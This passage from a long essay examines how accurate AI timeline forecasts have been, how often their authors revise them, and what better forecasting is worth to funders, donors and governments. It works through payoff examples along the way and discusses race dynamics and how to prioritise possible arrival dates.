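| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These groups clearly differ, so the finding that experts resemble laypeople doesn't hold, though this doesn't mean the experts are more accurate. Armstrong still saw a preference for forecasts of 10 to 25 years in every group but the last, although he called the data "incredibly sparse".

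The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems. Until human-level AI exists, a forecast can only fail by being too early, so any list of failures will make forecasters look too optimistic. For example, a 1970 prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 1990 had failed by 2012, but a 1970 prediction for 2050 could not have failed by then.

People who publish predictions may also be unusually confident. This is less of a problem for Michie's 1972 survey because he asked a group of computer scientists, but most of them also chose dates that have passed without human-level AI.

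AI Impacts suggests some indirect evidence about accuracy. Predictions differ by a century or so, so many must be wrong, though together they could still be informative. Most older predictions also have a similar spread to recent ones, which is weak evidence that forecasters haven't learned much from events in between.

### Forecasts of the next few years

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and other threats. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities the two groups had given to four of the AI results.

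| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but on average the experts gave the four results about 2.5 times the probability that the other group did. If the results were independent, we could multiply each group's probabilities together, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four, and the true ratio is probably nearer 2.5 to 1.

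The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50–4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, and they expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, had already concluded from case studies that models do better than expert judgement. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends, so they might do worse on a technology that changes quickly.

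People who follow AI closely predicted 2025 much better. Epoch AI scored 421 volunteers, most of whom worked in AI or had studied it.

| Indicator | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems, where 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
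| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

(OpenAI announced o3 soon after the survey opened, which raised the known FrontierMath score to 24% and gave later respondents an advantage.)

The revenue forecast was the worst miss in the table. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, but the forecast would still have been too low with the correct one, about $6.4 billion, because many volunteers expected revenue to double or triple and it grew 4.8-fold.

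In 2026, even optimistic forecasts of AI test scores were too low. In his October comparison, Todd says he had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. The best score reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue at the end of 2026, but by Todd's figures they had $100 billion by July. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

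The time horizon also grew faster than expected. In LEAP's spring survey, the median forecasts of all three groups put the longest 80% time horizon at 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Todd dates the three-hour mark to April.

Todd's explanation is that progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Extending the trend is therefore a good rule only if the forecaster knows which trend will continue.

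Cotra did much the same in January 2026, when she forecast what the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 hours to allow for faster recent growth, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 came out, she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours.

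Cotra's correction may have been too large. METR's November update put the leading models at about 40 hours, and at its latest doubling time they would reach about 50 hours by the end of December. That is twice her January median and half her March guess. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since then. Still, Cotra is a careful forecaster, and she quadrupled her estimate because of a single impressive model. Her new estimate may have been about as far off as the old one.

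### A famous maths problem

Forecasters' largest known error about AI concerns mathematics. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Less than two years later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, that he had found with Claude.

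Other forecasts were closer but still late. Murphy and colleagues report that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. It sets a stricter test, requiring the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Alpöge guided Claude's approach, so the Metaculus forecast could still turn out to be right.

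In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate why it is hard to predict when some events will happen. People are fairly good at predicting how long familiar work will take, such as making a video game, but bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea, and mathematicians seldom try. If human-level AI needs new ideas, its arrival could be just as hard to predict, and it could come much sooner or much later than the median forecast.

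But the error about maths doesn't mean the same researchers' date for HLMI is decades too late. The Riemann hypothesis is one precisely stated problem, and a computer can check the proof. HLMI has to do every task, including many that nobody can specify or check as well.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario that is unusually easy to grade because it predicts specific numbers for specific dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of predicted progress took about a year and a half. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%.

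The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data centre construction. The group itself estimated that AI's uplift to research, on which the scenario's later events depend, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. In November, though, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. This reversal within a year is probably due as much to poor data on uplift as to real changes in it.

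In August the group raised its overall grade to 70–90%. It had also dropped some older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, so the two grades aren't fully comparable. Lifland and colleagues list failures that the percentages leave out, such as China not having merged its AI projects into a single national effort.

The difference between 65% and 90% moves the date by only nine months. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take 32 months, until December 2027. At 90%, it would take 23 months, until March 2027. Both dates assume that the ratio of actual to predicted pace stays constant, which is doubtful if AI starts to speed up its own development.

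The group's members gave median forecasts later than the scenario's dates, so a pace below 100% also doesn't mean that their forecasts were too early. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers treat it as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. The group calculates that at 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

Some well-known people in AI have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 prominent predictions, and by September four of the five with an outcome had failed:

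- Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The number of radiologists in the US rose 17% between 2014 and 2023.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

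The one prediction that came true was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Five predictions are too few for a meaningful success rate. The website also selects the most attention-grabbing claims, and AI models do part of the checking.

Todd judges company leaders less harshly because he considers how late their predictions came true. He finds that what they predicted would happen in six months mostly happened in six to 18 months. Amodei's prediction shows how both judgements can be fair. It had not come true by its deadline, but Claude now writes more than 80% of the code at his company. Hinton made a different kind of mistake by assuming that better AI would mean fewer jobs.

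### Forecasters who keep changing their dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts repeatedly since publishing *AI 2027*.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) | |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Late 2029 (Automated Coder) | Early to mid-2032 (Automated Coder) | A new model |
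| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons and, for Kokotajlo, a lower threshold |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added to the model |
| November 2026 | 2027 (Superhuman AI Researcher) | 2027 (Superhuman AI Researcher) | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The table understates the last revision because the milestones differ. A Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build than an Automated Coder, but Lifland now expects it at least two years earlier than he predicted in August for an Automated Coder. The earlier changes were less abrupt than they seemed in the press. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) show in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their medians had moved gradually.

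Changing a forecast isn't a fault in itself. Someone who knows they will move their forecast earlier should do so now, so a good forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable and go in both directions. Lifland's December 2025 range included his present view.

The reasons for the revisions are more worrying. The later dates came with a new forecasting model, and some of the movement in April came from judgement. AI Futures Project says Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. His forecast therefore depended partly on his reaction to one product, as Cotra's March guess did.

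The November revision relied mostly on one measurement, and a forecast that can move by two years because of one report could easily move back. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR estimated that Anthropic's capability scores were rising by about 29 points a year, up from about 15. METR's lowest alternative estimate was only 1.1 times the old rate, which would have given little reason to move the date.

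New data won't necessarily make these forecasts more certain. The AI Futures Project told a reader that a year of data should narrow the range on average, but that the range could widen if the milestone seemed further away. Growth in compute and staff is likely to slow, so the remaining probability would spread over more years.

### Does short-range accuracy carry over to human-level AI?

Accuracy in forecasting next year's benchmarks seems to be a poor guide to who is right on longer-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. Epoch AI's volunteers also did about equally well whether they expected HLMI before or after 2030.

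Whether a missed benchmark forecast should change someone's date for human-level AI depends on why they chose that date. Someone who expected HLMI in 2050 because they thought test scores would rise slowly has good reason to move the date earlier, but someone who expected scores to rise quickly and reveal little about real work has much less reason. The forecasts for 2026 could lend the second view some support, since test scores beat most expectations while GDP and employment hardly changed, though the rapid growth of revenue counts against it.

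Forecasters can learn more by checking the assumptions behind a date, which they can do long before anyone knows when transformative AI will arrive. Scott Alexander did this for Cotra's 2020 model, in a review that a commenter quotes under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. But she expected algorithms to improve about 30% a year, and Alexander puts the actual rate at 200%. Over six years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about five and the second by more than 700.

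Waiting to see whether long-range forecasts come true is a very slow way to test them. Suppose one person gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2030 and another gives 5%. If it arrives by then, the first person gave that outcome ten times the probability the second did. If it doesn't, the second person gave that outcome only 1.9 times the probability the first did (95% against 50%). Several such dates may have to pass without human-level AI before the evidence clearly favours the second person, and even then, both people could have been reasonable.

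The tournament's next group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is the AGI question that depends on Nick Bostrom's opinion. Experts gave it a 9% chance, and superforecasters gave it 1%.

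## What is better forecasting worth?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's recent progress, and more research might make them more accurate. Whether that research is worth paying for depends on what people would do differently with better forecasts. The standard measure is the value of information, the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before. By this measure, even an accurate forecast is worth nothing if it wouldn't change anyone's choice.

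### A worked example

Suppose a foundation thinks human-level AI has a 40% chance of arriving soon and a 60% chance of arriving late. It can choose a fast plan, such as putting experienced people to work on today's models, or a slow one, such as training a new generation of researchers. The payoffs are in arbitrary units.

| Plan | AI soon (40%) | AI late (60%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
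| Fast | 10 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Slow | 2 | 9 | 6.2 |

Without a forecast, the foundation should choose the fast plan and expect 6.4. With a perfect forecast, it would always choose the better plan and expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 9 = 9.4, a gain of 3.

Now suppose the forecast is right 80% of the time, whether AI is coming soon or late. If the foundation follows it, the expected payoff is

0.32 × 10 + 0.08 × 2 + 0.48 × 9 + 0.12 × 4 = 8.16.

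The first two terms cover a right and a wrong forecast when AI comes soon, and the last two cover the cases where it comes late. The forecast is worth 8.16 − 6.4 = 1.76.

Finally, if the foundation also has a robust plan that yields 8 whenever AI arrives, it can expect 8 without any forecast. The same forecast then adds only 0.16, although it is as accurate as before.

| How often the forecast is right | Gain without the robust plan | Gain with the robust plan |
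|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.52 | 0 |
| 70% | 1.14 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.76 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 2.38 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 1.40 |

If the foundation can choose only between the fast and slow plans, it is so close to indifferent that a forecast barely better than a coin toss helps. If it can also choose the robust plan, a forecast has to be right more than 75% of the time to help.

The robust plan is the best choice whenever the chance that AI comes soon is between about 14% and 67%. A study that raised the foundation's estimate from 20% to 60% would be remarkable but shouldn't change its plans, whereas one that raised it from 60% to 70% should.

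The payoffs are invented, so the example can't show what real research is worth. But it helps explain the dispute, because people who disagree about the value of this research often disagree about how good the robust plans are.

### The case that most plans don't depend on the date

Brundage (2022), in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*, argues that the right actions are mostly the same for any reasonable range of dates. He says companies need better ways to assess the risks of their systems, governments need competent staff and serious regulation, and developers need to coordinate so that they don't all reinvent the same safety tests. Brundage, who was then working on policy at OpenAI, had seen few cases in about a decade in the field where a more confident date would have helped much.

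(An unnamed poster's note on a LessWrong copy of the post says "I no longer stand by this post". The original has no such note. The note also withdraws support for Cotra's report, which Brundage's text never mentions, so it probably comes from whoever posted the copy.)

Brundage also thinks the research has already delivered most of its benefits. By 2022, surveys, public statements by leading researchers and government reports had made it respectable to take the possibility of AGI this century seriously. The example shows why those early gains could have been large. Suppose an official thinks there is only a 5% chance that AI will come soon, and so chooses the slow plan. If the real chance is 40%, that plan is worth 6.2 and the robust plan 8. Convincing the official gains 1.8, about eleven times as much as the foundation gets from its 80% forecast. Once officials accept the 40%, further precision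 adds little. Brundage suspects that those who still reject it after seeing so much evidence won't be persuaded by slightly more.

His best evidence comes from his own work between 2020 and 2022, when he and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images because they knew what their own company and others were building. This didn't help them prepare much, since the date was only one of many unknowns. Somebody still had to examine each system when it appeared, because some of its risks were impossible to foresee, and people who had ignored the earlier forecasts still had to hear about the problem.

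Brundage said he would reconsider if people could show him realistic cases where different dates, within a reasonable range, led to substantially different policies.

### Budgets, careers and laws

In the comments under *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*, the researcher Carl Shulman gave examples of choices that seem to depend on when AI will arrive. Supporting a preferred AI company, intervening in chip production or paying for political campaigns could use billions of dollars a year. If such spending helps only when AI arrives within ten years, a donor should be willing to pay twice as much for the same result when the probability of arrival in that period doubles. Brundage doubted that these choices depended on the date as much as they seemed to, but said he would mention them as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the post.

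A donor can adjust a budget by any amount, unlike the decision in the worked example, so every change in the probability should change the spending a little. Small errors still do little harm. Suppose each doubling of a budget brings the same additional benefit. A donor who overestimates the probability by 10% then loses the equivalent of about 0.5% of the ideal budget, while one who overestimates it by a factor of two loses 31%. Shulman's argument is therefore a stronger case for research that might correct large errors than for research that refines a good estimate.

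The expected date of AGI also affects the value of slow projects. Another commenter pointed out that a technology that takes 30 years to have its effect is less than half as important if the median date for AGI is 20 years away, since AGI will more likely than not arrive first.

People choosing careers face a similar problem, but they can't pursue several plans at once the way a donor can split money among them. Someone who starts a five-year course of study contributes little if the important decisions come in three years. Some choices are less risky than they seem. The forum writer tlevin considers a master's degree fairly flexible because it is still quite useful if AI doesn't transform the world before 2029. Research meant for a later date is riskier, since researchers must guess what AI will be like by then.

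The best choice of legislation can also depend on when the danger arrives. A law that takes four years to pass and enforce would come too late for a danger two years away, so a government might do better to rely on powers it already has. If the danger is ten years away, the new law may well be the better choice. A government that can easily do both doesn't need to know the date, because its plan works in either case.

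### Does alignment research depend on the date?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, johnswentworth (2022) argues that the date AGI arrives hardly affects which projects these researchers should choose. He estimates that, at any given time, a team could turn its best idea into a working system within about 18 months. If AGI is further away than that, researchers should look for better ideas, whether they have ten years or a hundred. For decisions about training new people, he puts the threshold at about five years.

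In the comments under the post, Daniel Paleka objected that the date is closely related to what the first dangerous AI will look like. An AI that arrives soon will probably resemble current models, so methods for examining those models should still work, while one that arrives in 20 years may have a completely different design. johnswentworth agreed that the design matters a great deal but recommended studying it directly instead of estimating a date. Zach Stein-Perlman warned that readers might wrongly extend the post's argument from alignment research to policy, where people do find the date useful. Ivan Vendrov thought the date got so much attention because many people use it to decide whether to work on AI safety at all.

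In 2022, johnswentworth wrote that most people who estimated the date were very confident it was more than 18 months away. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, while the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put HLMI in 2047. These are different milestones, but if the first could quickly lead to the second, some forecasters now see a substantial chance that less than 18 months remain. By johnswentworth's rule, the date has become relevant to alignment research, though only the chance of very early arrival matters. Brundage made a similar exception for extremes such as one year versus 100.

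### The Future Fund's prize

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20% and offered $500,000 to anyone who published an analysis that moved its estimate to 10% or 45%. It made similar offers for its estimates of a 60% chance of AGI by 2100 and a 15% chance that, if developers built AGI by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of its future potential.

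*Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* objected that so much money would tempt researchers away from solving the problem. Someone could predict everything about AGI perfectly without making it any safer. The post's author also thought that people learn more about forecasting from trying to solve problems than they learn about solving problems from forecasting, and that forecasters would run out of valuable things to discover sooner than people working on solutions.

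A commenter replied that the information was worth a lot to this fund, which might have moved almost all its grants into AI if it had concluded that the risk was high. The author largely accepted this and later considered the original objections less important. The reply seems right, because the value of information grows with the amount of money that depends on it. If a fund spends $100 million a year, and an analysis has a one-in-ten chance of making that money 10% more effective, the analysis is worth about $1 million in the first year. For a donor who gives $100,000 a year, it would be worth about $1,000.

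Nobody can check whether the prize would have improved the fund's grants, because the competition soon shut down. Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor, which awarded $225,000 to six entries.

The prize's thresholds are still a useful test of newer forecasts. In February 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, which already exceeds the prize's upper threshold for 2043. The LEAP experts' answers imply about 27% by 2043, close to the fund's starting point. The definitions differ, but only the Metaculus forecast would have given a fund that trusted it reason to change its plans. A fund would therefore benefit more from learning which group is more reliable than from a more precise estimate from either group.

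### Has forecasting research improved any decisions?

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that donors from the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as possible with their money, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting of all kinds. The post's author, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, thinks this money has achieved little compared with donations to other causes, which have freed hens from cages and saved people from malaria. The author knows of hardly any case where a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision, and suspects that people keep funding forecasting because it is an enjoyable game that feels productive.

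The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. He says the institute's work has informed AI companies' safety policies and that the institute has advised senior US national security officials, but he can't publish most of the details. His best public example is the 2022 tournament, whose participants expected AI to saturate most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks wouldn't settle people's disagreements about AI's effects. The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, told the institute that this played a part in its decision to offer grants for better benchmarks.

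One such case is weak justification for tens of millions of dollars in grants, though others are probably confidential. Commenters also pointed out that forecasts can influence a decision without improving it. One argued that if superforecasters put the risk of extinction far too low, advising companies on the basis of their views could make safety policies worse. Judging the benefit requires comparing the decision with what the organisation would otherwise have done, and apparently nobody has published such a comparison.

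In the benchmark example, the research was useful because it showed that a popular kind of evidence wouldn't resolve the disagreement. That changed what a funder paid for, even though it didn't change anyone's estimate of when AGI would arrive.

### When a forecast does harm

If a single decision maker understands how reliable a forecast is, seeing it can't leave them worse off on average, because they can always ignore it. But it can when rivals see the forecast too. Suppose two countries can each develop AI carefully or race. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

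| | Both careful | It races alone | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI soon | 8 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| AI late | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

If both countries think there is a 40% chance that AI will arrive soon, each does better by being careful, whatever the other does, and both get 8. If they instead have a perfect forecast, they stay careful when AI is coming late and still get 8. But when it is coming soon, each does better by racing, so both race and get 3. The perfect forecast therefore lowers each country's expected payoff from 8 to 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.

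This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that real countries are in one. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, countries might stay careful even after a forecast that human-level AI will arrive soon. But officials may not see it that way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It adds that racing encourages secrecy, which would make it harder to debate the risks in public.

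*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment on what makes people take such risks. Participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing which round would be the last, and falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. The game was simple and didn't test forecasts, but it suggests that news about who is ahead could be more dangerous than news about the date. Forecasts of early dates might even help if countries can make agreements and check that the other side keeps them, since both would prefer 8 to 3.

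Forecasts can also harm people who trust them too much. Suppose the foundation from the first example treats a forecast that is right 60% of the time as if it were certain. It will choose the fast or slow plan based on the forecast, for an expected payoff of 6.92. That is 1.08 less than the 8 it could have got by ignoring the forecast and choosing the robust plan.

The critic titotal made this kind of complaint about *AI 2027*, arguing that such scenarios lead people to base serious life decisions on a flimsy model that looks like rigorous research. He would rather they chose plans that can withstand extreme uncertainty. *The practical value of flawed models* defends detailed forecasts and argues that he is too confident that nobody should popularise them. The example supports titotal if a good robust plan exists. Without one, the same misplaced trust in a 60% forecast would do no harm, because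 6.92 is still more than the 6.4 the foundation can expect on its own.

Misreading a median is a more common mistake. Someone with a median of 2029 might drop a project that would do most of its good in 2031, even though by their own estimate there is up to a 50% chance that human-level AI won't have arrived by then. Forecasters could prevent some of this by publishing the whole distribution instead of a single year.

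### Cheaper forecasts

Whether a small gain justifies paying for a forecast depends on the price, which is falling quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI system whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040. The system's forecast was 7%, which took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. Another system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster 5–10%. A team of human superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars.

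If one unit in the worked example is worth $100,000, the foundation's gain of 0.16 is worth $16,000. It should therefore buy a forecast that costs $8, but not an equally reliable one from a human team that costs $30,000.

On short-range questions, AI forecasts seem to be about as reliable as those of professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. But the professionals took the top four places in the individual ranking, so it still matters to choose a good AI forecaster or combine several. A team of all 274 AI systems did far worse than the team of the best ten.

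The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Its human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the test questions concern topics such as sports results and temperature records, which are easier than the new and poorly documented problems that decision makers bring to forecasters. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but independent work supports part of its case. For some questions, the test gives forecasters the current prediction market price, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that neither the superforecasters nor any of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price. A system that mostly repeats market prices is little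 help when no market exists, and there is usually no market on a company's or government's own plans.

Nobody has shown that AI systems can forecast the arrival of human-level AI. Like human superforecasters, they have a track record only on questions that resolve within months. Astral Codex Ten asked two of these systems how likely the US and China were to agree a treaty to slow AI down, verified by monitoring data centres, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. Scott Alexander, whose movement is working for such a treaty, decided that the question was too unusual for them. He may be right, but people will be tempted to dismiss any forecast they dislike for the same reason.

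Cheap forecasts are most useful for tracking indicators. Someone could ask forecasting systems every week how many chips companies will install next year or whether a certain benchmark will saturate, then check the answers within months. That would also show where the systems are unreliable before anyone depends on them for harder questions.

### Politics as the larger unknown

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best-known AI forecasters built their reputations on technical questions, while the future of AI increasingly depends on politics. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario in which language models become chatbots, then assistants that write notes to themselves and work as agents. Most of that happened, but he also expected much more AI propaganda than appeared, and an internet split into separate ideological systems.

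Nardo thinks the questions that now matter include whether the US and China will negotiate, how the public will react to an accident and whether tension over Taiwan will interrupt the supply of chips. Forecasters can't answer any of these by extending a trend. Two scenarios that share a lead author are a small sample, and technical forecasts have also gone badly wrong, but the general point is plausible. In 2026 governments began to intervene in the release of models, which nobody could have predicted from a chart of test scores.

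To include politics in the worked example, suppose the robust plan is to introduce regulation, which is worth 12 if the government is willing and 4 if it isn't, with equal chances. The plan is still worth 8 on average. A political forecast that is right 80% of the time lets the foundation switch to the fast plan when the government looks unwilling, which raises the expected value to 8.4. That gain of 0.4 is two and a half times what an equally reliable forecast of the date would add. But if the political forecast is right only 70% of the time, it is worth nothing. So even if politics matters more than the date, political forecasting may not be the better investment, because forecasters may not be accurate enough.

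### Which research is worth paying for

Better estimates of the chance that AI will automate AI research within two or three years could change many plans, because that is roughly how long it takes to carry out a safety project, train people or pass a law. Another survey that moves the median for HLMI from 2047 to 2044 would probably have little effect. The key evidence includes how much AI speeds up research and what would limit further acceleration, and much of it is inside the companies. Paying for outside assessments like METR's is therefore likely to be better value than further analysis of public data. Several forecasters have already moved their dates by years because of one assessment, and a second at another company would help to show whether they were right to do so.

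Long-range forecasts are more useful when they concern the consequences of a choice. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* observes that forecasters usually ask whether something will happen, while decision-makers ask whether they should do something. A regulator gains little from learning that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 if that doesn't help it choose between its options. It would gain more from an estimate of how much each safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. In the experience of the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, such conditional forecasts are often the most helpful kind. But nobody can check most of them, because the regulator will adopt only one option.

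He says the institute is also trying to identify the people who forecast AI best. This takes little extra work, because LEAP already collects the forecasts, and it could help a funder decide whether to act on Metaculus's dates or LEAP's. But a list of the best short-range forecasters won't settle that choice if accuracy on next year's benchmarks continues to be a poor guide to accuracy on longer-range questions.

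## How should people act while the date is uncertain?

The date of human-level AI will probably stay uncertain until shortly before it arrives, so anyone who wants to prepare has to start without knowing it. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) called the general version of this problem the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, nobody can predict its social effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, society depends on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

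*AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* (Shen, 2026) argues that AI makes the Collingridge dilemma worse because it develops quickly, its workings are opaque and it spreads through many industries at once. If AI automates AI research within two or three years, there may be very little time between when it is too early to know AI's effects and when it is too late to change them.

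### Which dates deserve the most effort?

One approach is to weight each possible arrival date by its probability times its leverage, Forethought's term for how much good extra effort would do if AI arrived then. Suppose AI has a 25% chance of arriving early, and an hour of work does three times as much good if it does. Early and late arrival then deserve equal weight (0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1), although late arrival is three times as likely.

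There are two main reasons to think that people's work to reduce AI's risks will have more effect if AI arrives early. Fewer people will have worked on those risks by then, so each person's contribution matters more. Preparation for arrival in 2027 also can't be put off, whereas much of the work for 2045 can wait until the 2030s.

Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* accepts that early arrival would find the world less prepared, but replies that some work for later dates has to start now too. It also argues that preventing an AI takeover is worth only as much as the future that follows:

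benefit = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover.

Two members of the group estimated the second factor for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research, using a scale from 0 (AI has taken over) to 1 (the best achievable future).

| AI research automated by the end of | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
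| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both estimates are highest for 2035. A handful of people are more likely to use AI to seize power if it arrives earlier, and authoritarian governments are more likely to control it if it arrives later. If 2027 and 2035 were equally likely, someone should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more for a 2027 arrival than for a 2035 one, or by at least 54% more on the second set of estimates.

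Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately plausibly meet this condition. It doubts that funders do, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, need the world to avoid an AI takeover first. Forethought thinks the world is more likely to avoid one if AI arrives late, so it tentatively advises these people to focus on dates around 2045.

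The group admits that it might have ranked the dates differently on another day. A larger problem is that differences of 30–50% in the value of the future are small compared with the disagreement about probabilities. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, while LEAP's experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. Anyone who weights dates by leverage still has to decide which forecasts to believe, and must also rely on guesses about leverage. Concentrating on early dates also means acting when people know least about what to do.

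### Which work should come first?

Some kinds of work lose more from delay than others. In his 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord set out which kinds people should do early.

Ord's main reason for waiting is that people are "nearsighted" about the future. A researcher might spend ten years on one approach to AI safety, then find that the danger comes from something else or that companies would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specialised research done far in advance has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

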